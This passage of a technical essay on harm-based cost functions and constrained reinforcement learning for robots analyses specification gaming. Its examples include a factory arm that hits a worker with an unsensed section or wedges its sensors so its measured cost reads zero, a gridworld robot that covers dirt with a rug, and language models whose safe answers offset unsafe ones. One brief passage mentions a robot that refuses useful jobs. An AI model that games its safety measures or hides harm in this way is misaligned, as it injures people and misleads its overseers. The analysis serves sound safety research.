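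Their remedy is to subtract λh from the person's expected benefit, so somebody again has to choose a weight, λ. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the one with the greatest average benefit reduced expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%. A designer could presumably put a budget on expected harm instead. Either method needs a causal model to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which no contact sensor provides.

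### Harm by doing nothing

Whether inaction can count as harm depends on the default that the robot's behavior is compared with. If the default is to do nothing, a robot that stands by while a toddler eats pills causes zero harm by definition, because its behavior matches the default. The same inaction counts as serious harm if the default is what a competent carer would do. For negligent medical decisions, Richens and colleagues suggest comparing with standard clinical practice, but there is no such standard for what a household robot owes the people around it.

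Weld and Etzioni expect problems with a "vigilant" robot, one that prevents people from harming themselves. The robot doesn't know what people are trying to do, so it might tidy up in the middle of somebody's work. Users would probably find it extremely annoying. It might even refuse useful jobs so that it could spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

Penalizing the robot for every injury nearby has similar problems. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages an investment and is penalized for variation in the return. However large the penalty, the assistant never takes a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, and with a penalty weight above 0.0032 it reduces or cancels the investment. It is penalized for ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. A robot penalized for every accident in a workshop would have a similar reason to stop people from working.

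### When a crude stand-in is enough

Many robots don't need a theory of harm. Suppose the worker would certainly be unhurt if the factory arm were switched off. Then h is always the difference between being unhurt and the worker's actual condition, and an ordinary cost function can record that difference if the sensors can detect it. The problem returns if the worker would otherwise lift the parts by hand, because the arm may then prevent more injuries than it causes.

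Separation distance is even simpler. A designer can assign a cost of 1 to any step in which the arm moves while someone is within a set distance, and set the budget to 0. If that distance gives the arm enough time to stop, the designer doesn't have to know how much a blow would hurt. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its Gemini Robotics ER 2 model can detect people nearby and safely stop a robot when someone comes too close. It describes this as a key requirement in standards for robots that work alongside people.

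This approach counts many harmless moments as violations, which is acceptable if the arm can wait. It also misses a part that the gripper throws across the room, but an engineer can put up a screen. The approach depends on the setting staying as the engineer expects. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was actually avoiding heat sources, which works in a cool building where only people are warm, but could fail with a person in thick protective clothing.

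The designer can also add to an incomplete list, for example by adding a cost for vases after the vase breaks. If each cost has its own budget, the new cost needs a limit, but the old limits stay the same. I would expect a sensible factory to work this way. For one arm doing one job, the list might stop growing fairly soon, but a robot that works in people's homes is a much harder case.

### What injury records add

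Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks give some idea of how much a home robot's list would have to contain. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of them to test whether AI models that control robots recognise dangerous instructions. The paper describes the relevant rules as "hard to exhaustively enumerate", and its examples include not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, carrying a wine glass upright and not pointing a knife at a person.

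Geometry can cover the last two, with limits on the tilt of the glass and the direction of the blade. It can't cover the first two, because the danger depends on what the object is, whether the stove is on and who is eating. For example, serving peanuts could kill a guest who is allergic to them, even if the robot moves exactly as it does when it serves other guests safely.

Sermanet and colleagues used records from about 100 US hospital emergency departments to find less obvious dangers. A language model turned cases from 2023 into short scenarios with safe and unsafe actions. In one, a school custodian has just mopped a corridor before students change classes, and the unsafe action is to leave without putting up warning signs. A robot that did this could cause someone to slip after it had left, without touching anyone or breaking a speed limit.

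*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. Its questions cover several things that the simulated costs leave out, including which injury is likely, how severe it would be, and whether a proposed action would make it more or less likely. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her. Any cost based on the robot's distance, speed or contacts would be the same whether or not the robot spoke. In another part of the benchmark, the task is to identify the last moment in a generated video when someone could have prevented the injury.

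Three leading models from September 2025 correctly identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average, and whether it was highly severe in 88.7%. They did worse at predicting consequences, with best scores of 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for how severe the injury would be afterwards. On the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a moment within half a second of the human answer 56% of the time. These models are now old, and Google DeepMind calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 its safest robotics model yet at following safety constraints. The pattern still supports Richens and colleagues' point that judging harm means predicting what different actions would lead to.

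Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether software can extend a list of rules. They had a language model write rules in plain English from altered photographs of homes and offices, invent situations in which a rule would give the wrong answer, and amend the rule accordingly. For one list, amendments raised agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best list reached 84.3%, so its answers still differed from people's in about one case in six. Encouragingly for advocates of lists, rules written from the photographs also improved judgements about the hospital injuries.

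Taken strictly, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the software amended the law to require the robot to minimize harm. The amended law is better, but it relies on the word "harm", which the cost function is supposed to define. A language model can make a reasonable guess at what the word means. A designer could have such a model judge each proposed action and return a cost of 1 for a violation, but the model's mistakes would then become mistakes in the cost function.

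Robot developers can combine the two approaches. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system in which a model reasons about the meaning of a situation and lower-level software handles collisions. In such a system, a geometric cost would need to cover only the harms that geometry can describe.

### Measuring what a cost function misses

The ASIMOV benchmarks test the judgement of AI models. They don't test cost functions on the same injuries, but a similar method could. Researchers would collect descriptions of injuries, simulate each one with a robot as the cause or as a bystander that could have helped, and check whether the cost rose before the injury happened. They would also simulate harmless episodes, because a cost that rose in every episode would pass the injury tests without distinguishing harmful episodes from harmless ones.

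A coverage test should report results separately for each level of severity. Otherwise, a cost function that catches all 90 bruises but none of the 10 fractures in a set of 100 cases would score 90%. The test should also rebalance the hospital data, as both ASIMOV papers did, so that common injuries don't crowd out rare ones. Emergency departments seldom see people who were merely frightened, and their records don't focus on robots, so the sample would also need interviews with workers and reports of robot accidents and near misses.

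To test whether a list can be completed, the researchers would add a cost for every injury it missed and then try a new batch of cases. If the misses in successive batches of 100 fell from 30 to 12 to 3, the list would be becoming more complete. A further 300 cases without a miss would then give 95% confidence that the list omits fewer than about 1% of such injuries. If every new batch still contained 20 misses, adding entries would not be working.

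The researchers should run this test separately for a factory cell and for a home, because I expect the misses to stop appearing much sooner in the factory. They should also repeat it after training a robot on the finished cost function, because a robot that earns reward by getting around the list may cause injuries that no hospital has recorded.

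## Do constrained agents game the cost function?

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on a written objective in a way its author did not intend. The best-known cases involve reward functions, but an agent can also game a cost function if it can lower its measured cost without doing less harm.

Suppose one section of the factory arm has no contact sensor, and training finds a fourth way of working, called Reach-around. With this method, the arm makes 95 parts per shift and touches the worker four times, three of them with the section that has no sensor. The last two columns subtract 10 points per contact. The first counts only measured contacts, and the second counts all of them.

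| Way of working | Parts | Measured contacts | Actual contacts | Score on measured contacts | Score on actual contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 4 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Careful | 80 | 1 | 1 | 70 | **70** |
| Slow | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Reach-around | 95 | 1 | 4 | **85** | 55 |

The agent chooses Reach-around under either a penalty of 10 or a budget of 1. Three ways of working appear to meet the budget, and Reach-around makes the most parts of the three. But when actual contacts are counted, Reach-around breaks the budget and has the lowest score in the table.

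The arm can learn to exploit its blind spot without knowing that it has one. Its movements vary during training, and some happen to bring the unsensed part past the worker. Work shifts with those movements combine high output with low measured cost, so the algorithm makes the movements more likely.

Without Reach-around, a budget of 1 led to three Fast shifts before the multiplier reached 9 and the arm switched to Careful. With Reach-around available, the multiplier reaches 3 after one Fast shift, and the arm switches to Reach-around because it then scores 92 against 88 for Fast. Reach-around's measured cost equals the budget, so the multiplier stops rising. The training record would look excellent to an engineer, because the arm meets the budget quickly and makes 15 more parts per shift than it would with Careful, but the worker still gets four contacts.

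### What a hidden contact is worth

Hiding one contact saves the arm λ points under a fixed penalty. Under a budget, it lets the arm make another contact elsewhere and gain whatever extra output that allows.

With the original three ways of working and a budget of 2 contacts per shift on average, the best schedule is Careful on two shifts out of three and Fast on the third, which makes 86.7 parts per shift. If the arm could hide one contact per shift, it could average three while appearing to stay within budget. It would then work Fast on two shifts out of three and make 93.3 parts per shift, a gain of 6.7 from hiding the contact.

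That is also the penalty at which Fast and Careful score the same, and the Lagrange multiplier moves around it. In the earlier example with a budget of 2, the multiplier went back and forth between 6 and 8. To put this generally, let V(d) be the highest reward available within a budget of d, and let λ* be the multiplier at the best solution. λ* is the rate at which V rises as the budget loosens, so hiding a small amount of cost, h, gains the agent

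V(d + h) − V(d) ≈ λ* × h

Under a fixed penalty of λ*, hiding h would also gain the agent λ* × h. Switching from a penalty to a budget therefore doesn't weaken the incentive to hide cost while the budget is binding, that is, while it holds the reward down. Hiding larger amounts may gain the agent less under a budget. For example, hiding three contacts per shift would let the arm work Fast all the time and gain 13.3 parts, whereas under a fixed penalty of 6.7, hiding the same three would be worth 20 points.

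The incentive can be stronger during training, because the multiplier keeps rising while the measured cost is over budget. Suppose engineers fit the missing sensor, which removes Reach-around, but the arm can wedge its sensors against a bracket so that they record nothing. Wedging takes time, so the arm makes only 65 parts per shift, and it touches the worker four times. With a penalty of 10, Careful scores 70 and wedging scores 65, so the arm doesn't wedge its sensors. With a budget of 0, the multiplier rises until it passes 15. Wedging then beats Careful, the measured cost drops to 0, and the multiplier stops rising. The arm now touches the worker four times per shift under the stricter limit, compared with once under the penalty of 10.

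A fixed penalty of 16 would have led to the same behavior, so the problem is the size of the weight. But the designer who wrote "0 contacts" never chose a weight of 16. If the arm can't meet the budget without gaming the cost function, the multiplier can grow without limit, and eventually even a trick that greatly reduces the arm's output scores better than working normally.

A rising multiplier can also have no effect. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a budget of 0. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The agent practises in a learned model of its environment, which predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The multiplier rises whenever the real cost exceeds the budget, so it grows without limit. But the multiplier times a predicted cost of 0 is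 still 0, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action.

The factory arm would behave this way with Elbow, the earlier method in which it hits the worker with a joint its sensors don't cover. Suppose a camera counted the real contacts and updated the multiplier, but the arm still learned from its own sensors. Elbow would still score 95 however high the multiplier went, though the rising multiplier would at least warn the engineers. They get no such warning when the same faulty sensor feeds both the arm and the multiplier.

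### When the budget has room to spare

If the most rewarding behaviour already meets the budget, the multiplier falls to 0 and the agent gains nothing by hiding cost. Under a fixed penalty, it would still gain from every unit it hid, however little cost there was.

Suppose that on a new job the Careful way of working is now the fastest, making 100 parts with one contact. Elbow still makes 95 parts with six contacts and a measured cost of 0. Under a budget of 2, the multiplier is 0 and the arm uses Careful. Under a penalty of 10, Careful scores 90 and Elbow scores 95, so the arm uses Elbow and the worker gets six contacts instead of one. Any fixed penalty above 5 has the same effect.

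Budgets have this advantage over fixed penalties only when they aren't constraining what the robot does. It could matter most for robots with many limits. If only two of a robot's ten budgets constrain it, the robot has a reason to hide two kinds of cost, whereas ten fixed penalties would give it a reason to hide all ten.

Room in the budget does not prevent harm that directly increases reward. If Elbow made 105 parts in the new job, the arm would choose it with or without a budget. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the related point that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still exploit an error in its reward function. *CRAX* describes it as a good feature of its tasks that an agent within its budget can still earn more by finding more refined strategies, but Reach-around would also count as one of these.

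Even with an accurate sensor, an agent can go as close to causing a cost as it likes without being penalised. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that the limited cost usually records only whether a collision happened, so a robot's distance from an obstacle matters only if the designer includes it in the cost. A policy that meets the limit around obstacles of the size used in training may have no margin left around larger ones. For example, a robot that learned to pass a centimetre from a worker's sleeve could hit someone in a thick coat.

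### When can a proxy be hacked?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when gaming is possible. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that somebody actually wrote down. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two reward functions. In other words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other.

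A proxy can leave something out without being hackable. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives points for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe by this definition. If it gives points only for the attic, it is not safe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

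A cost with a minus sign is a reward, so the definition also applies to measured and actual contacts. For the four ways of working in the table, the two counts are not hackable. Reach-around ties with Careful on measured contacts and with Fast on actual contacts, so the counts never put two ways of working in opposite orders. The arm still chooses Reach-around because it also earns points for parts. The scores in the last two columns of the table combine parts and contacts, and they rank Reach-around and Careful in opposite orders. An agent can therefore game a cost function that gives a more harmful behaviour the same cost as a safer one, if the more harmful behaviour earns more reward.

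The two counts themselves become hackable if the arm can randomly choose how to work each shift. If it works Fast on 30% of shifts and Slow on the rest, it averages 1.2 measured contacts and 1.2 actual contacts. Switching from that mix to Reach-around lowers the measured count but raises the actual one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose among all random policies, a proxy reward is normally hackable, meaning that a change in policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their theorem covers any set that contains a policy together with every small variation on it. The proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two such sums both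 vary but rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

They list constrained reinforcement learning among possible alternatives to maximizing a reward, but the theorem is also relevant to budgets. If some policy stays strictly below the budget, so do all sufficiently small variations on it. The set of policies that meet the budget therefore has volume, so by the theorem the written reward remains hackable within that set unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true objective does. A budget of 0 is different because it can forbid an action completely, and a small variation might bring that action back. But one could remove the forbidden actions and apply the same reasoning to the remaining choices.

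Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists, even if it ranks the policies less finely than the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this result by requiring the policies to differ in more than one direction, so a list of two is too short. A factory could use the idea by restricting its robot arm to a few tested routines, although the theorem doesn't identify the right proxy for them.

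An agent also may not find the hack in a hackable proxy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it takes into account policies that are truly good but score badly, which training is unlikely to discover. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and a result counts as hacking only if it is truly worse than that policy. With Careful as the reference and 10 points off per actual contact, Reach-around is worse by 15 points.

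### Harm that the objective leaves out

The theorem about hackable proxies doesn't show how bad the result can be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes that people value. In the model, every attribute that people value uses some of a shared resource, and the robot keeps improving the ones in its objective. The paper proves that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute left out of its objective ends up at its minimum.

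Once the robot has finished optimizing, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resource to improve a mentioned attribute.

This argument also applies to budgets. Suppose the arm's reward counts parts, its budget limits sensed contacts, and neither includes unsensed contacts. The arm can still increase its part count by making more unsensed contacts, without changing the number of sensed contacts.

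Some of the model's assumptions fit a factory less well. It assumes that the robot optimizes completely, but engineers stop training at some point. It also assumes that safety always competes with output, but a screen between the arm and the worker might protect the worker without slowing the arm. A second theorem gives conditions under which the robot eventually reduces people's well-being below any given level. This requires that an unmentioned attribute can become bad enough. A small arm's strength and reach limit the harm it can do, though a heavy industrial robot can kill someone.

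One of the remedies is to constrain the robot to keep every attribute its objective doesn't mention exactly as it was. Any improvement in the objective is then a real improvement. This constraint resembles Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" rule applied to everything at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of things unchanged.

They also consider people who keep revising the objective. Improvement is guaranteed if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough, and has an objective that always includes the attributes that currently matter most. This supports adding costs as problems appear, as long as somebody can see them. The cost record would not reveal Reach-around, though a worker's complaint about bruises would.

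### A robot that covered the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) reports an experiment in which a cost function removed a known form of gaming. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares that contains four pieces of dirt and a bin. It has 40 steps, in which it can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, but the true reward is the number of pieces that reach the bin.

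Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. Their average sensor scores were nearly the same, at 24.0 for the policy that covered the dirt and 23.9 for the policy that carried it away. The first policy binned nothing, while the second binned an average of 3.6 pieces.

A robot trained for 500 episodes on the sensor's score, with small hints to guide it towards the dirt and the bin, learned to cover dirt and binned none. Osei then added a cost of 1 each time the robot covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying a piece at the end. Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view therefore falls into one of three cases:

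| What happens to the dirt | Gain on the sensor | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot puts it in the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding up the rows gives

proxy = true + cost

where "proxy" is the total gain on the sensor. The cost measures exactly how much the sensor overstates the robot's work. If a hard limit stopped the robot from incurring more than K units of cost in an episode, the true reward would be at least the proxy minus K, every time. For example, a gain of 3 on the sensor with a limit of 1 would guarantee that at least two pieces reached the bin.

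Osei trained the new robot with a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost instead of such a limit. Covering a piece of dirt earns 1 point on the sensor, so it now loses a point overall. The penalty was easy to choose because the designer knew how many points the trick earned. After 800 episodes, the robot covered nothing and binned two of the four pieces.

Osei says that this robot also stopped abandoning dirt, but the reported figures don't support that. Its cost was 1 with no covering, so by the definition of the cost it must have ended the episode holding a piece of dirt. Discounting may have contributed, because with a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that comes 14 or more steps later counts for less than the point earned immediately for picking up the dirt. The sensor figures also conflict slightly. Both robots finish with a score of 23, a gain of 3 from the starting score of 20,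 but the paper lists a gain of 2 for the first robot.

Unlike the first robot, the second also learned from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every batch of experience. In an earlier version, the software overwrote those recordings during training, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the first robot. The cost alone was apparently not enough, but it's unclear how much the cost and the recordings each contributed, because no robot was trained with the recordings but without the cost. Both robots were trained on one layout, and Osei makes no claim about others.

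Most importantly, Osei wrote the cost for tricks that were already known. The experiment shows that a designer who can list every trick can remove the robot's incentive to use them. It doesn't test what a robot does when the list is incomplete, which is the critics' concern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) says that hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than discouraging it would, but that their guarantees depend on the quantity they actually control.

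### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

More direct evidence about gaming a limit comes from language models. Some developers fine-tune a model with two learned scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness, and require that the average cost stay at or below 0. An individual answer counts as safe if its cost is 0 or less. Safe RLHF, one such method, enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

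*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) identifies "safety compensation", in which very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Suppose a model gives two answers, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit on average cost even though the second answer is unsafe. One experiment started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make it safer.

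Their remedy, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). The two answers then count as 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 can fall to 0 only if the second answer becomes safe. The algorithm trains the model only to be more helpful when an answer is safe, and to be both more helpful and less harmful when it isn't. The penalty weight rises, up to a cap, while unsafe answers remain, and it never falls.

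RePO was tested on Alpaca-7B, a small language model, against Safe RLHF and SACPO, two methods that limit average cost. The cost model used in training judged one set of answers, and GPT-4 judged another.

| Method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
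| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

In Safe RLHF, the average cost was 12.5 points below the limit, yet the cost model still classified more than 9% of the answers as unsafe. This could happen without any error in the cost because the limit applied only to the average.

The last two columns may also show models exploiting errors in the learned cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that this cost penalizes harmless answers for containing words such as "lock picking". The cost model's figure was 20 points higher than GPT-4's before training, 39 points higher after Safe RLHF, and 24 points higher after RePO. We would expect the larger gap after Safe RLHF if training had lowered the measured cost more than the harm. However, GPT-4 mostly judged answers to different questions, so the gap could also mean that Safe RLHF's improvements carried over less well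 to new questions.

Safety compensation, in which safe episodes make up for unsafe ones, is possible with an indicator cost only if the budget is above 0, because the cost is never negative. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that meets a budget of 25 although one episode in ten has a cost of 100 and the rest have none. Negative costs cause trouble in robotics too, as He and colleagues found when they rewarded a robot for moving away from hazards.

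### Limits that reduced gaming

Constraints have also prevented some reward hacking. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. The reward combined two automatic scores, one for how closely the model's reply matched the words of a real reply and one for whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers averaged several other measures of the text's quality and variety as a stand-in for human judgement.

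When they trained the model on one score alone, overall quality first rose and then fell, while the score kept increasing. They call the turning point a proxy point. They then used multipliers to bring both scores to their proxy points and hold them there, while keeping the model as close as possible to its original version. This produced better text than maximizing a weighted sum of the scores, even with the best weights from 10 runs, and was more stable when they trained three times as long.

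The constraint works here because it removes the reason to raise a score past the point where it is reliable. Something similar might help the factory arm. If its reward stopped increasing at 80 parts, Reach-around would no longer beat Careful, but the two would tie, so the reward still wouldn't favor Careful.

Moskovitz and colleagues had to measure true quality to find the proxy points. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse. They also developed a version that finds the points within a single training run, but it still requires measuring true quality from time to time. For a robot, that would mean counting actual contacts or injuries, at least occasionally. An engineer who did that could discover Reach-around directly.

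*IR³* (2026) estimates which parts of a language model's learned reward come from exploits, and one of its methods uses a Lagrange multiplier to cap the estimated amount of reward hacking. This estimate serves as the cost function, so any exploit it misses doesn't count towards the cap.

### Evidence from robots

There is little direct evidence of a constrained robot learning to lower its measured cost while continuing to do harm. Recent studies come close in different ways, but none establishes this.

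*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them reported by the researchers involved. Some systems gamed a training signal, and others broke constraints that their designers thought the environment imposed. Dharna and colleagues argue that the problem persists in modern models. The cases make it plausible that agents would game costs too, but a designer's assumption about what an environment allows is different from a cost with a budget.

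Simulated robots do exploit faulty sensors when the fault affects their reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, gave a four-legged robot a bonus for combining high contact force with forward speed, to imitate an overloaded motion sensor. A running robot got a bonus for moving fast with its front end low, and a robot arm got 50 points for staying in a small region for 15 frames. Robots given standard training learned to collect these bonuses at the expense of the real task. The paper's method, which rejects experiences that would lead to behaviour the agent currently rates as worse, largely avoided this.

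The closest result involving a cost function comes from Li and colleagues. In three simulated navigation tasks, one of their comparison methods learned a cost function from judgements of behaviour, then trained a robot to keep that cost within its limit. The robot kept the learned cost within the limit, but its true cost was above the safety threshold, as critics predict. This result alone doesn't show gaming, because a cost function that was too lenient about everything would produce it even if the robot didn't exploit particular errors.

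An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would simulate an arm working beside a person and leave a fifth of the arm's surface without contact sensors. The simulator would record every contact, but training would use only those the sensors detected. A second arm would have sensors everywhere, but they would miss a fifth of contacts at random. The second arm has no blind spot to learn to use, so if it averages one measured contact per shift, it should average about 1.25 actual contacts. If the first arm also averages one measured contact but three or four actual ones, it has learned to touch the person where the sensors are missing.

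The researchers should train both arms under budgets from very loose to 0, and under fixed penalties equal to the multipliers those budgets produce. They should repeat each combination perhaps ten times, as Opryshko and colleagues did, and plot measured and actual contacts throughout training. If the multiplier argument is right, a binding budget and its matching penalty should produce similar numbers of hidden contacts, and hidden contacts should become more common after long periods over budget. Loose budgets should also produce fewer hidden contacts than an ordinary fixed penalty, such as 10 points per contact.

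## Does learning costs and budgets from people remove the problem?

Advocates of cost functions argue that software can learn them from people, so nobody has to write them by hand. A factory manager who couldn't define a dangerous shift may still recognise one on video. Researchers have tried to learn people's limits from three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What a person does | What the software infers | What the designer still supplies |
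|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Does the job safely | Which more rewarding behaviour the person was avoiding | The reward, and the range of constraints to consider |
| Safe-or-unsafe labels | Marks an episode, or part of one, as safe or unsafe | The cost of each step, and sometimes the budget | The reward, and either a budget or the share of episodes that must be safe |
| Comparisons | Says which of two episodes was safer | An order of episodes from least to most costly | The reward, and some way to mark where "safe" ends |

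### Inferring a limit from safe work

Suppose an experienced operator runs the factory arm by remote control and always works in the Careful way, making 80 parts with one contact. Software given the reward can calculate that Fast would have made 100 parts, and infer that something about Fast is probably forbidden. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this reasoning to look for a constraint that forbids the highly rewarding behaviour the expert could have chosen but didn't.

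The demonstration doesn't show what the operator disliked about Fast. It might have been the contacts, the noise or the wear on the motors. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Methods therefore generally treat the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) takes the reward as given, and some of its data came from people walking around an obstacle.

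The demonstrator also supplies the budget. When Kim, Swamy and colleagues learn from a single task, they set the budget to the cost the expert incurred. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, whose tests include real highway driving, likewise recovers limits that the expert meets on average per episode. The designer doesn't have to choose the number, but if an operator tolerates two contacts per shift, the learned budget will allow two contacts per shift.

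### Labels on whole episodes

People can label a robot's behaviour without being able to do its job. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use labels to learn an indicator cost, while the designer sets the budget. An evaluator watches an episode, which the software divides into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The software doesn't know which moment was the dangerous one, so it gives every step the label of its segment and calculates

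estimated chance that a step is safe = g / (g + b)

where g is how often that kind of step appears in safe segments and b is how often it appears in unsafe ones. The learned cost is 1 if the result is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each label covers a whole shift, and the arm reaches for the parts bin once per shift. If 30 shifts were safe and 40 were unsafe, the estimate for reaching is 30/70, or about 0.43. The learned cost then treats reaching as unsafe, although it hurts nobody. The method can't mistake an unsafe step for a safe one if the labels are correct and cover every kind of step, because an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment. It therefore tends to make robots too cautious. Shorter segments reduce the error but require more labels.

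Chirra and colleagues tried this on 11 simulated benchmark tasks. In seven, the budget was 0 and one label covered a whole episode. In the other four, robots had to reach a place or push a box within a budget of 35 or 40, and the evaluator labelled every time step because the robots touch obstacles so briefly. In seven of the 11 tasks, robots with the learned cost earned roughly 80% or more of the reward from the best run with the true cost. On one of the tasks of reaching a place, they earned 24.7 points against 26.2 and stayed within the budget, but on a box-pushing task they earned only 2.7 against 6.0.

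When the learned cost made a robot too cautious, the researchers raised the budget. This improved performance, but they note that someone then has to tune the increase, and that too large an increase removes the safety guarantee.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, withhold the budget from the software as well. The evaluator marks an episode unsafe if its total cost exceeds a limit, and the software has to infer both the cost and the limit. Their simpler model uses

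chance that an episode is safe = σ(d − Σₜ cₜ)

where d is the learned budget, cₜ is the learned cost of step t, and σ (sigma) is a function that turns any number into a probability. Adding 5 to the budget and 5 to every episode's total cost changes nothing, so the labels can't show which version is right.

Gaps in the data cause a more practical ambiguity. Suppose a manager accepts every Careful and Slow shift and rejects every Fast one. If each contact costs 1, any budget from 1 to just under 4 fits those decisions. If training later produces a way of working that involves three contacts, a learned budget of 3 would allow it, even if the manager would reject it.

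Low and Kumar's main model doesn't estimate a budget. It gives each step a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors to get the chance that the episode is safe, so an episode whose steps have factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 has a 45% chance of being safe. The designer then sets the share of episodes that must be safe. Low and Kumar chose 90%, because 100% would make the robot very conservative. If a factory used this method, the designer would still have to decide what share of shifts may be unacceptable, though not how many contacts are acceptable in a shift.

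Both models were tested on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden budget of 25. The main model produced safe policies in all 12. On seven of the eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, it earned between 79% and 99% of the reward of an agent that knew the true cost and budget, and on the eighth it earned more. The simpler model failed badly on two of these eight tasks, with average costs of 100 and 284. Training with the main model used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled episodes per task, in addition to the labelled recordings the model had already learned from.

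The main model's learned cost usually peaked just after the true cost passed 25. This helps a robot stay within the limit, but it is a poor record of harm. If a manager rejected any shift with more than one contact, such a model would assign most of the cost to the second contact, even if the first hurt just as much. An inspector couldn't tell from the learned cost how many contacts there had been, so the budget would be less useful as a limit that outsiders can check.

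### Comparisons between behaviours

In their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues learn mainly from comparisons. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn choices between pairs into scores:

chance that episode 1 is judged safer = σ(C₂ − C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the learned total costs of the two episodes. If the second costs 1 more than the first, the chance is about 73%. Only the difference matters, so comparisons alone can't show whether both episodes were fine or both were terrible. Li and colleagues therefore collect a safe-or-unsafe label for each episode too. They train the cost model to put safe episodes at or below 0 and unsafe ones above it, which makes 0 the budget.

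Even a perfect ranking isn't enough, because the budget limits an average. Suppose nine shifts in ten have no contacts and the tenth has 30, averaging 3 per shift. A learned cost that scored the bad shift at 10 would still rank it last, but the average would now be 1, and the arm would seem to meet a budget of 1. Li and colleagues found that the standard model makes this kind of error. True costs are often low with a few very high exceptions, because one collision tends to lead to more. The model spreads its estimates too evenly to match that pattern. Their main remedy is a "dead zone", which pushes the scores of unsafe episodes above a margin instead of just above 0.

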